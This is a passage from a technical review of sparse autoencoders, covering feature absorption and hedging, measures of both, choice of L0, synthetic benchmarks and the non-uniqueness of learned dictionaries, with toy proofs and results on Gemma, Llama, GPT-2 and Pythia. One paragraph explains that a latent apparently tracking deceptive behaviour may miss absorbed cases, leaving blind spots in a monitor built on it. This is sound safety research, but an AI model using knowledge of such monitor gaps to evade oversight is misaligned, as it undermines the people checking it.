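In the proof, the child's column can grow longer than 1, which is why the loss at δ = 1 is 0.25 instead of 0.27. A longer column always permits a smaller latent value, so part of the reduction in loss is unrelated to absorption. The conclusion still holds with the column rescaled to length 1. When both features are present, the two latents then sum to 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which falls from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.62 at δ = 0.5 and 1.41 at δ = 1.

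The argument covers only dictionaries of this form. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) instead connects hierarchies to partial minima, points where changing the encoder alone or the decoder alone cannot reduce the loss. In its example, one latent responds only to Border Collies and another responds to the other three dog breeds. Training can settle in such a state even if a better dictionary exists.

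Absorption is also visible in the weights. The parent latent's decoder column is u, but its encoder row is u − v, and the cosine between the two is 0.71. Someone who compared only the column with a known concept direction would see a perfect match and not notice that the latent fails to detect some cases. Chanin and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between encoder and decoder could be a sign of absorption, although it can have other causes.

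### Weaker forms of absorption

In these examples every feature has the same strength whenever it occurs. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary, the parent latent no longer switched off completely:

| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

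A single child latent can only add parent and child in a fixed ratio. The values in the table imply that its column supplies about 0.78 units of the parent for each unit of the child, and the parent latent fires weakly to make up the difference. When the parent's strength is below about 0.78 times the child's, there is no shortfall, so the parent latent does not fire. Chanin and colleagues call this *partial absorption*. A researcher who set a firing threshold of 0.3, for example, would miss the parent in all three rows that contain the child.

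Absorption also does not require the child feature to strictly imply the parent. In another run, the child occurred with the parent 95% of the time and alone 5% of the time. When both were present, the parent latent's value was 0.67 instead of 1.00. There is therefore no sharp line between absorption and the general problem of correlated features, though absorption differs from hedging, in which the dictionary has no separate latent for the second feature.

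Removing the L1 penalty did not prevent absorption either. Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK autoencoder, which keeps the largest latents across a whole batch of inputs so that an average of k fire on each. The data had 12 features: a parent present in 40% of inputs, a child present in 60% of those, and ten independent features present in 15% of inputs each. A clean dictionary needs an average of 0.40 + 0.24 + 1.50 = 2.14 active latents per input, but k was 2. An absorbed dictionary needs only 1.90, and absorption appeared. Designs of this kind encourage absorption because they limit the number of active latents, so leaving the parent's latent off allows another to fire and reconstruct something else.

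### The word "short" in Gemma-2-2B

For language models, Chanin and colleagues chose a property with indisputable labels, the first letter of a token. Gemma-2-2B gives first letters reliably, even though its input does not spell out the letters within a token. Each prompt listed a few words with their first letters and ended with a new word for the model to label. The researchers recorded the activation at the new word and trained a logistic-regression probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens, keeping the rest for testing. They took latents from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection of JumpReLU autoencoders, using widths of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

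One of these autoencoders, in layer 3, has 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Its latent 6510 looks like a detector for "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of firings that are correct, and recall, the share of S words on which the latent fires.) But latent 6510 does not fire on "short", even though the probe classifies the word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085 fires instead, as it does on "SHORT" and other variants of the word.

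Latent 1085's column has a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other S words, so the two latents add about the same amount of the "starts with S" direction.

To check that the model uses this contribution, Chanin and colleagues set one latent at a time to zero and measured how far the correct letter's score exceeded the average score of the other letters. Zeroing latent 1085 reduced this difference by more than 6, a factor of about 400 in the odds, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. When they removed the component along the probe direction from latent 1085's column and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. That component accounts for 1.4% of the column's squared length (0.12²), and the remainder, which presumably carries the meaning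 of "short", has little influence on the answer.

In the toy experiment, the absorbing column had a cosine of 0.71 with the parent's. The overlap in Gemma is far smaller. If the columns of latents 6510 and 1085 share only the probe direction, their cosine is about 0.6 × 0.12 ≈ 0.07. A search for nearly co-linear latents would miss this pair, even though one has taken over the other's function for the word "short". So strong overlap is a poor guide to where absorption has happened.

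### Probes and latents compared

Chanin and colleagues repeated the comparison across the Gemma Scope collection. For each letter, they took the latent whose encoder row was most similar to the probe. Most letters had one or two obvious candidates. They got nearly identical results when they instead chose the single latent that best predicted the letter.

No autoencoder matched the probes' average F1. Letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall when L0 was low, meaning few latents were active, and the reverse when L0 was high. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. Rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0, so no single setting is best for every letter.

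The comparison is arguably unfair, because the probe is trained on the labels and the autoencoder never sees them. Chanin and colleagues reply that they tested only latents that already looked like first-letter detectors, and that a latent is interpretable only if it behaves as its activations lead people to expect. This is a good answer if the question is whether people can trust their descriptions of latents, but it does not show that the autoencoder has lost the information. In the toy example, checking whether either the parent latent or the child latent fires detects the parent perfectly, and in Gemma the same check on latents 6510 and 1085 would catch "short". But one must know which latents to combine, and finding them required a probe trained on labels.

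Labelling a latent from its strongest activations doesn't reveal the words it misses, because it doesn't activate on them. Chanin and colleagues give the example of a latent that seems to track deceptive behaviour. If absorption keeps that latent from activating on some cases of deception, a monitor built on it would miss them, and the latent's activating examples wouldn't show which cases they were.

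The same gaps may explain the uneven results of an editing experiment. The researchers zeroed the latent for a word's real first letter and set the latent for another, randomly chosen letter to its usual value. In the best autoencoders, in layers 7 to 9, this often changed the model's answer, but the answer switched completely for some words and did not change at all for others. Zeroing a latent that is already at zero has no effect, so this kind of edit should work less well on absorbed words.

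### When several latents share a concept harmlessly

A concept can be split across several latents without hidden exceptions. In a layer-0 autoencoder with 16,000 latents, Chanin and colleagues found two latents for the letter L. One fires on tokens that begin with lowercase "l" and the other on tokens that begin with capital "L". They do not consider this ordinary splitting a problem, because both latents are easy to find and the finer distinction is sometimes more useful.

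Chanin and colleagues detect splitting with a *k-sparse probe*, a classifier that may use only k latents. They count a latent as part of a split if adding it raises F1 by more than 0.03. For L, a second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. For N, even the second latent added almost nothing. By the 0.03 threshold, splitting was more frequent in sparser autoencoders.

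*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses sets to distinguish splitting from absorption. In splitting, several narrower latents in a larger dictionary divide up the inputs that activate a broad latent in a small one, with little overlap and nothing left out. In absorption, a broad latent remains but does not activate on part of a child concept. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one of the narrower categories is "none of the others". On this view, "starts with S" has split into "short", perhaps a few other words, and all remaining S words.

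The mathematics supports that view, since both arrangements replace overlapping categories with exclusive ones and so use fewer active latents. The difference still matters to someone reading the dictionary, because a person could guess and check "capital L" and "lowercase l" but can describe "S words other than short" only by listing its exceptions. A k-sparse probe will not find those exceptions, because a latent that covers a single word adds far less than 0.03 to F1.

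### Measuring absorption

The original measure of absorption looks for clear-cut cases. For each letter, Chanin and colleagues first use the k-sparse probe to collect the main latents, including any harmless splits. They then find the words on which all of these are silent but the full probe is right, and estimate the effect of zeroing each active latent on the model's spelling. A word counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and leads the next latent's effect by at least 1.0. The absorption rate is

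(number of absorbed words) / (number of words the probe classifies correctly)

Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspection and report that a range of values gives similar results. Absorbing latents typically had a cosine similarity of 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe, well above the cut-off.

They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including L1 and TopK designs they trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. In Gemma Scope, the absorption rate rose with dictionary width and with sparsity. The effect of width weakens the case that larger dictionaries will separate concepts better. A wider dictionary has room for more word-specific latents, and each of those could absorb the first-letter feature.

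This measure probably undercounts, because it ignores words on which the main latent fires weakly and words for which several latents share the parent's direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it will answer, so zeroing latents at the word itself no longer changes the answer.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for sparse autoencoders, revised the measure to deal with these problems. Instead of zeroing latents, they calculate how much of the probe direction each one contributes to the reconstruction. A latent with value z and column w contributes z(w·p), where p is the probe direction scaled to length 1. If M is the total from the main latents and A the total from the others that contribute positively, a word's score is

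A / (A + M)

The score is 0 if the main latents already account for all of the probe direction in the activation. The final figure is the average over all words that the probe classifies correctly.

In the toy experiment's case of partial absorption, the child latent supplied 0.78 of the parent's direction and the parent latent supplied 0.22 when both features were at full strength. The original measure records no absorption because the parent latent fired, but the revised measure gives a score of 0.78.

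The revised measure can overcount absorption, whereas the original tends to miss cases. Karvonen and colleagues set no minimum cosine, no minimum contribution and no limit on the number of absorbing latents, so every active latent that points slightly towards the probe direction adds to the score, even if it has nothing to do with spelling. The measure also doesn't test whether the model uses the contribution.

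Karvonen and colleagues applied it to more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. In Gemma-2-2B, absorption increased with width in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka autoencoders, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size. Absorption decreased as L0 rose. Both trends agree with the original study. Better reconstruction did not always come with less absorption. Gated autoencoders, for example, reconstructed activations better than P-Annealing ones but had more absorption. The results differed substantially in the much smaller Pythia-160M, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to weaker representations of concepts such as spelling.

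### From first letters to animals

The argument for absorption applies to any parent and child concepts, not just spelling, if the model adds the parent's direction whenever the child is present, the dictionary has a latent for the child, and training rewards sparsity. Animal words share a component in Gemma's word vectors, which suggests that the first condition can also hold for categories of meaning.

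Spelling is an unusual hierarchy, though. "Starts with S" has thousands of children, many of them single tokens frequent enough to warrant their own latent, and the letter matters little for predicting most text. Whether a word refers to an animal, by contrast, depends on context (a crane may be a bird or a machine) and often matters a great deal for what follows. In the first version of the paper, Chanin and colleagues asked for examples unrelated to spelling. Karvonen and colleagues illustrate absorption with "pig" and "mammal" but measure it with letters, and the more recent *Tree SAE* (2026) also measures it with letters. The main reason is that the measure needs correct labels for every word.

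Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, supply the most direct comparison. They trained autoencoders with 24,576 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2 Small and measured absorption both for first letters and for ten families of concepts: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals. For the families they used natural occurrences of the words in a large text collection. The table gives the average share of a concept's representation that lies outside its main latents:

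| Design and L0 | First letters | Concept families |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, 60 | 11.6% | 49.2% |
| TopK, 120 | 21.7% | 52.7% |
| TopK, 240 | 23.1% | 54.3% |
| BatchTopK, 60 | 9.1% | 48.8% |
| BatchTopK, 120 | 25.3% | 55.2% |
| BatchTopK, 240 | 32.4% | 65.9% |

On average, about half of a family's representation was outside the latents that best detect the family, at least twice the share for letters. If spelling is a misleading stand-in for meaning, it seems to understate the problem. The comparison is rough because the family scores come from words in running text and the figures average over all ten families, so animals alone could be better or worse. Some figures also vary widely between training runs (the 52.7% has a standard deviation of 18 points). Several families, such as months, may have a circular structure that no single direction can capture, which would spread them over many latents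 even without a hierarchy.

In GPT-2, average absorption rose with L0, whereas in Gemma it fell. Incidental overlap may partly explain the rise, since more active latents make more small contributions that count as absorption. Under a stricter measure, which requires the main latents to be nearly inactive, first-letter absorption showed no consistent trend. As L0 increased from 60 to 240, it fell from 22.0% to 17.8% for TopK but rose from 14.8% to 28.1% for BatchTopK. The advice to reduce absorption by allowing more active latents is therefore based on Gemma and may not hold for other models. The amount of absorption also depends on the measure. For an existing autoencoder on Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi report first-letter absorption of 66.1% on the average measure and 17.0% on the strict one.

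Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, studied families from WordNet, but they use the word "absorption" for something else. In their model, each member of a family has the direction v + αrᵢ, where v is the family's shared direction, rᵢ is specific to the member, and α sets how much members differ. Suppose k members are present at once, as when a text mentions apples, bananas and pears, and each active latent costs λ. A dictionary with a column for each member reconstructs the activation exactly at a cost of λk. A dictionary with only the shared column costs λ plus an error of α²k. The shared column is cheaper when

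λ > α²k / (k − 1)

Zhang and colleagues call this outcome absorption, because the family's latent replaces the members' latents. Chanin and colleagues use the term for a different outcome, in which the members' latents survive and the family's latent fails to fire on some members. The member columns in *HiPACE*, v + αrᵢ, have the same form as the absorbing latent for "short". When only one member is present, as is usual for a single word, k is 1 and the formula favours these member columns, which Chanin and colleagues regard as the problem, over the shared column.

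In two layers of Pythia-160M, Zhang and colleagues compared how closely dictionary columns matched each family's shared direction and its members' directions. On families not used to design the test, the results followed the predicted order, with partial rank correlations of −0.61 and −0.91. Groups of unrelated words did not reproduce these results. This is evidence that dictionaries reflect semantic families, but the test examined only the columns, so it does not show whether a latent for the family fires on every member. Adding a family's direction to the activations also made the model favour the parent category's name. Adding the directions of individual members had the same typical effect, so the experiment did not isolate a parent that could be changed separately from its children.

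## One latent for two correlated concepts

Absorption occurs when a dictionary has separate latents for a parent and its child. But a language model probably represents far more features than any dictionary has latents, so many features have no latent of their own. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that when such a feature is correlated with one that has a latent, training mixes its direction into the other feature's latent. They call this *hedging*.

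### An autoencoder with a single latent

The simplest experiments used artificial activations with 50 dimensions and two features, whose directions u and v had length 1 and were at right angles. Feature u was present in 25% of inputs. The autoencoder had a single latent, so it could not represent both features separately. Chanin and colleagues varied how often feature v occurred with and without feature u:

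| Relation between the features | v present, given u | v present, given no u | Direction of the latent | Does a stronger L1 penalty help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | u | No need |
| v is a child of u | 20% | 0% | u plus about a quarter as much v | No |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | u plus some v | Yes, if the correlation is weak enough |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | u minus some v | No |

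In the independent case, the decoder's constant vector μ contained feature v with a weight of 0.2, exactly v's frequency.

A simplified calculation reproduces the pattern of signs. Suppose the latent has the same value whenever feature u is present and is otherwise zero. The best constant is then the average activation without feature u, and the best dictionary column is proportional to

u + [P(v | u) − P(v | no u)] v

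The bracketed term is 0, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1 in the four cases. This vector is also the difference in means for feature u. Hedging is therefore the same confounding that made the "beard" and "necktie" directions nearly coincide. A researcher with labels for both concepts can remove this confounding with a joint regression, but an autoencoder needs another latent to do so.

The L1 penalty helps only when mixing makes the latent fire more. If the features are positively correlated, a latent that includes some v also fires on inputs that contain v alone, which increases the penalty. Hedging was visible with a penalty coefficient of 0.001 and disappeared with 0.1. The penalty doesn't help when a child feature is mixed into its parent's latent, because the child never occurs without the parent and so adds no firings. It also doesn't help with negative correlation, because subtracting v from the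 encoder can only make the latent fire less.

### How much of the child gets mixed in

The parent-child case has an exact solution if the autoencoder has no constant, no biases and no penalty, and is *tied*, meaning that the encoder row and the dictionary column are the same vector w. If w has length 1, the reconstruction of an activation h is (w·h)w and the squared error is ‖h‖² − (w·h)². The expected loss is then

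E‖h‖² − wᵀMw

where M = E[hhᵀ] is the second-moment matrix of the activations. The first term does not depend on w, so the best latent is the direction that maximises wᵀMw, which is the top eigenvector of M.

Let p be the probability that the parent occurs alone and q the probability that both features occur. In the coordinates u and v, the matrix is

M = [ p + q, q ; q, q ]

With w = u cos θ + v sin θ, the quantity wᵀMw equals q + p cos²θ + q sin 2θ, which is largest when

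tan 2θ = 2q/p

In the experiment, p was 0.20 and q was 0.05, so tan 2θ = 0.5 and θ is about 13°. The child's weight is tan θ ≈ 0.24 times the parent's, close to the quarter that Chanin and colleagues observed. An earlier post about the project, also called *Feature Hedging* (2025), gives a quadratic equation with the same solution.

The squared errors show why the mixture wins:

| Input | Share of inputs | Error if the latent is u | Error if the latent is the mixture |
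|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 20% | 0 | 0.05 |
| Parent and child | 5% | 1 | 0.55 |
| Average over all inputs | | 0.050 | 0.038 |

The mixture makes a small error on many inputs but avoids part of a large error on a few. Some mixing lowers the loss whenever the child occurs at all, and the best amount grows with the child's frequency. Chanin and colleagues also plotted the loss for p = 0.3 and q = 0.1, and for p = 0.1 and q = 0.3. By the formula, the child's weight is 0.30 of the parent's in the first case and 0.85 in the second, where the latent represents the pair more than the parent. A penalty of 0.1 did not visibly move either minimum. In this simplified model, λ would have to reach 2 to make u the best direction, but a penalty that large would stop a latent from reconstructing a feature of strength 1 at all.

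Because squaring gives large errors so much weight, the post's researchers tried training with the squared error first and then switching to the unsquared error. In the example above, the average unsquared error is 0.050 for u and 0.083 for the mixture, so the switch favours the clean direction. This "snap loss" removed hedging in the experiments with one latent and two features. It failed when a parent feature had 14 children and always occurred with at least one of them. In a larger toy model with 20 features and five latents, it stopped working when the researchers raised the frequency of the features without latents from about 10% to 15%. It made no clear difference on language models.

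A hedged latent fails differently from an absorbed one. In the parent-child example, it detects the parent perfectly, firing on every input that contains the parent and on no others. But its column is slightly off the parent's direction (cosine 0.97), so steering with it also adds some of the child. In absorption, the parent's column is correct, but the latent misses inputs that contain the child. When two features are merely correlated, hedging can also harm detection, because the latent may fire weakly when only the missing feature is present.

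### Why changing the width trades one fault for another

Chanin and colleagues repeated the experiments on correlated features with two latents instead of one. The autoencoder recovered both directions perfectly, whether the correlation was positive or negative, even with the weak penalty that had allowed hedging before. So correlation alone does not prevent an autoencoder from separating two features if it has a latent for each.

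A second latent does not solve the parent-child case, because it makes absorption possible:

| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Reconstruction error | Pressure for sparsity |
| Latents | One of the two features has none | Each feature has one |
| Relation between features | Any correlation | Hierarchy, or something close to it |
| Parent latent's encoder row | Gains some of the child | Loses some of the child |
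| Parent latent's dictionary column | Gains some of the child | Stays correct |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | Less hedging | More absorption |

If a dictionary has a latent for "animal" but none for "bird", its "animal" latent will contain some of the bird direction. If a wider dictionary adds a "bird" latent, the "animal" latent can lose that component but may stop firing on birds. Widening the dictionary helps with concepts that are only correlated, such as beards and neckties, but with animals and birds it replaces one fault with another. A dictionary for a language model can have both faults at once, since it will have latents for some narrower concepts and not for others. The two faults have opposite effects on the encoder, so Chanin and colleagues tried to make them cancel by reweighting the losses of nested dictionaries.

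### Measuring hedging in Gemma and Llama

The true features of a language model are unknown, so nobody can directly check a latent for unwanted components. Chanin and colleagues tested for them indirectly by adding latents to a trained autoencoder. If an existing latent contains part of a missing feature, it should lose that part when the feature gets its own latent. They looked for this loss in the dictionary columns, because absorption by a new latent should change the existing latent's encoder row but not its column.

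They trained each autoencoder on 250 million tokens, made a copy with 64 extra latents, and trained both versions on another 250 million. Let δᵢ be the difference between latent i's columns in the two versions. The *hedging degree* is

h = average over i of ( ‖P_new δᵢ‖ − ‖P_rand δᵢ‖ )

P_new projects a vector onto the space spanned by the 64 new columns, and P_rand projects it onto the space spanned by 64 random ones. The average covers only the original latents. A positive value means the old columns changed more along the new columns than along random directions.

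Chanin and colleagues measured the hedging degree of autoencoders with 128 to 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B. It was much higher in narrow dictionaries, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer. The layer had little effect. L0 ranged from about 5 to 200, and BatchTopK autoencoders had a somewhat higher hedging degree at very low L0, but width mattered far more. BatchTopK autoencoders also had a higher hedging degree than L1 autoencoders, perhaps because the L1 penalty discourages mixing between positively correlated features. The researchers also tested autoencoders on Llama-3.2-1B, and none on either model had a hedging degree of zero.

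The measure may fall with width partly because it averages over all the original latents, and 64 new latents can hardly affect most of 65,536 old ones. Random directions are also a lenient baseline. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so new columns and ordinary changes during training may overlap for reasons unrelated to hedging. The measure also rises with the number of added latents until that number reaches about 250.

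In a related test with a larger gap between the result and the baseline, the post's researchers grew an autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B from 64 to 512 latents, adding 64 at a time. About 40–50% of the change in the existing columns lay in the space spanned by the new ones, compared with about 2% for a random space of the same size.

Chanin and colleagues added one latent to an autoencoder that had 8,192. The new latent fired on links to CSS stylesheets in web pages. Of the existing latents, number 3094 lost the most in the new latent's direction. It fires on "rel", the HTML attribute that states what kind of file a link points to. Stylesheets are one such kind, so the pair looks like a parent and child. This is one example, picked because it had the largest change, but it shows a latent's column becoming less mixed when a more specific concept gets its own latent.

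A latent could also be mixed because the model itself mixes the features. Shi and colleagues mention a calculation by Tom McGrath for a tiny network that stores two features in one dimension. The features' weights could become nearly equal when both features were important and often active, even though the features were uncorrelated. Extra latents could not separate features stored this way, so the changes in Gemma's columns count against this explanation, at least for the features that received new latents.

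### Too few active latents

A dictionary can have a latent for every feature and still mix them if too few latents may fire at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed this with five perpendicular features, each present in 40% of inputs, so that an average of two were active. The first feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were otherwise uncorrelated. A BatchTopK autoencoder with five latents and an L0 of 2 recovered every feature. They then set L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct dictionary. The latents for the other four features each picked up some of the first feature's direction, but none of one another's. When the correlations were negative, the unwanted components were negative too, and when there was no correlation, the latents did not mix features.

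Negative components could be especially common in language, because most topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for "French poetry" with a negative "Harry Potter" component. They suspect that steering with such latents pushes a model towards combinations that never occur in text, though they did not test this.

They also proved that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the loss when L0 is too low. Let A be the event that latent i fires while feature j is present but its own latent does not make the cut. Adding a small amount ε of feature j's direction to latent i changes the expected loss at the rate

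−2 P(A) E[mᵢmⱼ | A]

where mᵢ and mⱼ are the strengths of the two features. The rate is negative whenever A can happen, so gradient descent moves away from the correct dictionary. The proof assumes an autoencoder without a constant or biases, however, and strengths are always positive. It therefore predicts positive mixing even between independent or negatively correlated features, which the experiments did not show. The decoder's constant probably explains the difference, since it can account for the average contribution of a feature whose latent is silent.

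In a numerical example, feature u occurs alone on 40% of inputs and together with feature v on another 40%, and only one latent may fire. With the other latent held fixed, mixing the directions u and v in the ratio 60 to 40 reduces the expected loss from 0.40 to 0.154. If both latents can change, the columns u and (u + v)/√2, which form an absorbed dictionary, reconstruct every input exactly. For a parent and child, too low an L0 can therefore lead to absorption as well as hedging.

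A larger experiment used 50 features, with an average of 11 active at a time, and an autoencoder with 50 latents. The autoencoder recovered all the features at an L0 of 11, but every latent was mixed at an L0 of 5. An L0 of 18 also produced mixtures, though many latents were still correct. At an L0 of 5, the mixed dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the true dictionary with the same number of active latents had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare autoencoders by their reconstruction error at a given L0, which in this case would lead them to choose the mixed dictionary over the correct one.

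The direction in which L0 changed during training also mattered. An autoencoder that started at an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 still found the right features, but one that started at 2 and rose to 11 kept many wrong ones. With only 25 latents for the 50 features, the best L0 was about 7.6, the average number of the 25 most frequent features that were active at once. Some mixing remained even at that L0 because the dictionary was too narrow.

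### Which L0 is right for a language model?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a way to detect mixing without knowing the true features. If many latents contain part of the same feature, their columns become more similar. In the toy experiments, the average absolute cosine between pairs of columns was lowest at the correct L0. In autoencoders with 32,768 latents for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, this average rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. On a benchmark of more than 100 tasks, classifiers restricted to a few latents also did best when L0 was near 200. Most open autoencoders with a known L0 have values below 100, including the one whose "starts with S" latent misses "short".

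The figure of 200 conflicts with the first-letter experiments on Gemma, where single latents did best at an L0 between about 25 and 100. The results may differ because the benchmark's classifiers could combine latents, up to 16 in some tests, or because the best L0 varies between concepts. At an L0 of 750, some of Gemma's latents seemed cleaner than at 200 and others more mixed, so a single setting can be too low for some latents and too high for others.

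The cosine measure also assumes the true directions are close to perpendicular. It still worked roughly in a toy model where 50 features shared 40 dimensions, but the overlap there was random. If a model represents related concepts with overlapping directions, as Gemma's word vectors for animals and birds suggest, a correct dictionary would also have similar columns for those concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low.

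### Larger synthetic tests

Toy experiments with a handful of features don't show whether these faults matter when thousands of features interact. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies in which siblings are mutually exclusive, and the features also have weak correlations. On average, 34 features are active at once. The dictionaries had 4,096 latents, deliberately fewer than the number of features.

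The best latents, from Matryoshka autoencoders, reached an average F1 of about 0.88 as detectors of their closest feature, compared with 0.974 for logistic-regression probes trained on labels. The benchmark's activations are sums of feature directions by construction, so nonlinear features cannot explain the gap. Stronger correlations improved the autoencoders' reconstruction of the activations but made them slightly worse at detecting features, as hedging predicts. The benchmark combines hedging with absorption and superposition, so the 0.09 gap cannot be attributed to hedging alone. The probes show that linear readouts can detect nearly all of these features, but the autoencoders did not find those readouts without labels.

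*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used the same artificial data to check common quality scores, including two used to measure disentanglement. *Spurious correlation removal* starts with a probe trained on examples where two properties always coincide, such as being a doctor and being male. It then switches off the latents most associated with the unwanted property and measures how much of the bias disappears. *Targeted probe perturbation* switches off the latents for one class and compares the damage to that class's probe with the damage to the other classes' probes.

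On the artificial data, the first score became negatively correlated with true quality when the test switched off many latents. On Gemma-2-2B, both scores fell during training when the test switched off 500 latents, as if training made the dictionaries worse. Shi and colleagues report that a perfect dictionary given the exact feature values ranked below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries on scores of this kind. So a high score on these tests is weak evidence that a dictionary has separated correlated concepts. The most reliable score in Chanin's audit was a probing benchmark with 113 datasets, a version of the benchmark used to estimate that L0 should be near 200.

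## Whether a sparse decomposition is unique

Absorption and hedging are errors only if there is a correct dictionary that training failed to find, but nobody knows whether a language model has one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders that were identical except for the random seed that set their starting weights. Only 42% of the latents in one had a close match in the other.

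### Same data, different seeds

Both autoencoders had 32,768 latents and were trained on the sixth feedforward block of Pythia-160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order. Latents have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose matched them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder rows and once on the dictionary columns. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both runs, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

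On Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents in an autoencoder with 131,000 latents were shared across seeds. Among nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in any of the other eight. Some unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its alignment with the latent paired with it from the other seed was only 0.10. A researcher who had trained only the other autoencoder would probably have missed it.

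Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss function, which has many local minima. But seeds can disagree for another reason, and a dictionary can be wrong even when they agree:

| Problem | What better training would do |
|---|---|
| Several dictionaries fit the activations equally well | Nothing, because choosing between them takes a further assumption |
| Training stops at a dictionary that is worse than the best one | Help |
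| The wrong dictionary has the lower loss, as in absorption | Produce the wrong dictionary more reliably |

Unfinished training explains part of the disagreement between dictionaries. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai et al., 2026) compares autoencoders trained on small samples of activations from Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK autoencoders, the share of latents that matched the reference was 2% with 5 million tokens, 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already very close to the reference at 25 million, so two dictionaries can perform about equally well but share few latents. The paper also proves that the matches become exact as the data grow, provided that training finds the lowest loss and that only one dictionary, ignoring the order of its latents, has that loss. It is not known whether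 the second condition holds for language models.

More data did not remove all the disagreement between runs in GPT-2. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders with different seeds and compared their dictionary columns. About 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable share levelled off near 8% when they extended training to 10 billion tokens. Unstable latents contributed little to reconstruction and often responded to fragments of words. Their individual directions changed from run to run, but together they spanned much the same subspace.

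An artificial dataset with 100 features in 32 dimensions reproduced this pattern. Eight features were active at a time, and 20 of the 100 were confined to a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared under another seed only about a quarter of the time. Any two non-parallel directions in a plane can be combined to make every other direction in it, so the activations do not determine which of the 20 features were present. These features are therefore ambiguous in principle, and a family of concepts that lies along a curve could cause the same ambiguity. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that this ambiguity need not explain every unstable latent in GPT-2.

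Autoencoders with an L1 penalty were much more consistent. At an L0 of about 60, only 0.3% of their latents were unstable, although they reconstructed the activations less accurately than TopK autoencoders. Consistency does not prove that the latents are correct, because the L1 penalty also favours absorption, and the same error could appear with every seed. Autoencoders can also agree because they started from the same seed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that this was the case for every autoencoder in Gemma Scope.

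### Latents made of other latents

Changing the size of the dictionary also raises doubt about uniqueness. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning no unit breaks down into others. They took latents from a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 latents and added them one at a time to a dictionary of 768. Latents unlike any in the smaller dictionary, such as one for "make sure", tended to improve reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. Others duplicated what was already there, and some resembled several of the smaller dictionary's latents at once.

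Leask and colleagues tested whether such latents were compounds by training a second autoencoder, a *meta-SAE*, on the 49,152 columns of a large dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and reconstructed each column from about four of them. It split the column for "Albert Einstein" into latents for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with E. When a language model was given descriptions of a latent's parts, it picked the correct latent from five options 73% of the time.

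The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the columns. We should also expect some decomposition, because Park and colleagues' bird vector would break down into "animal" and a remainder even in a model that represents "bird" well.

Leask and colleagues attribute the compound latents to the pressure for sparsity. Suppose every input has one of three colours and one of three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, uses two of them to represent a blue square, while a dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, uses only one. If the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and their latents each have a value of 1, switching to the compound latent reduces the sum of the latent values from 2 to √2 ≈ 1.41. The loss is therefore lower with compound latents, even though colour and shape are independent.

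### When a sparse code is unique

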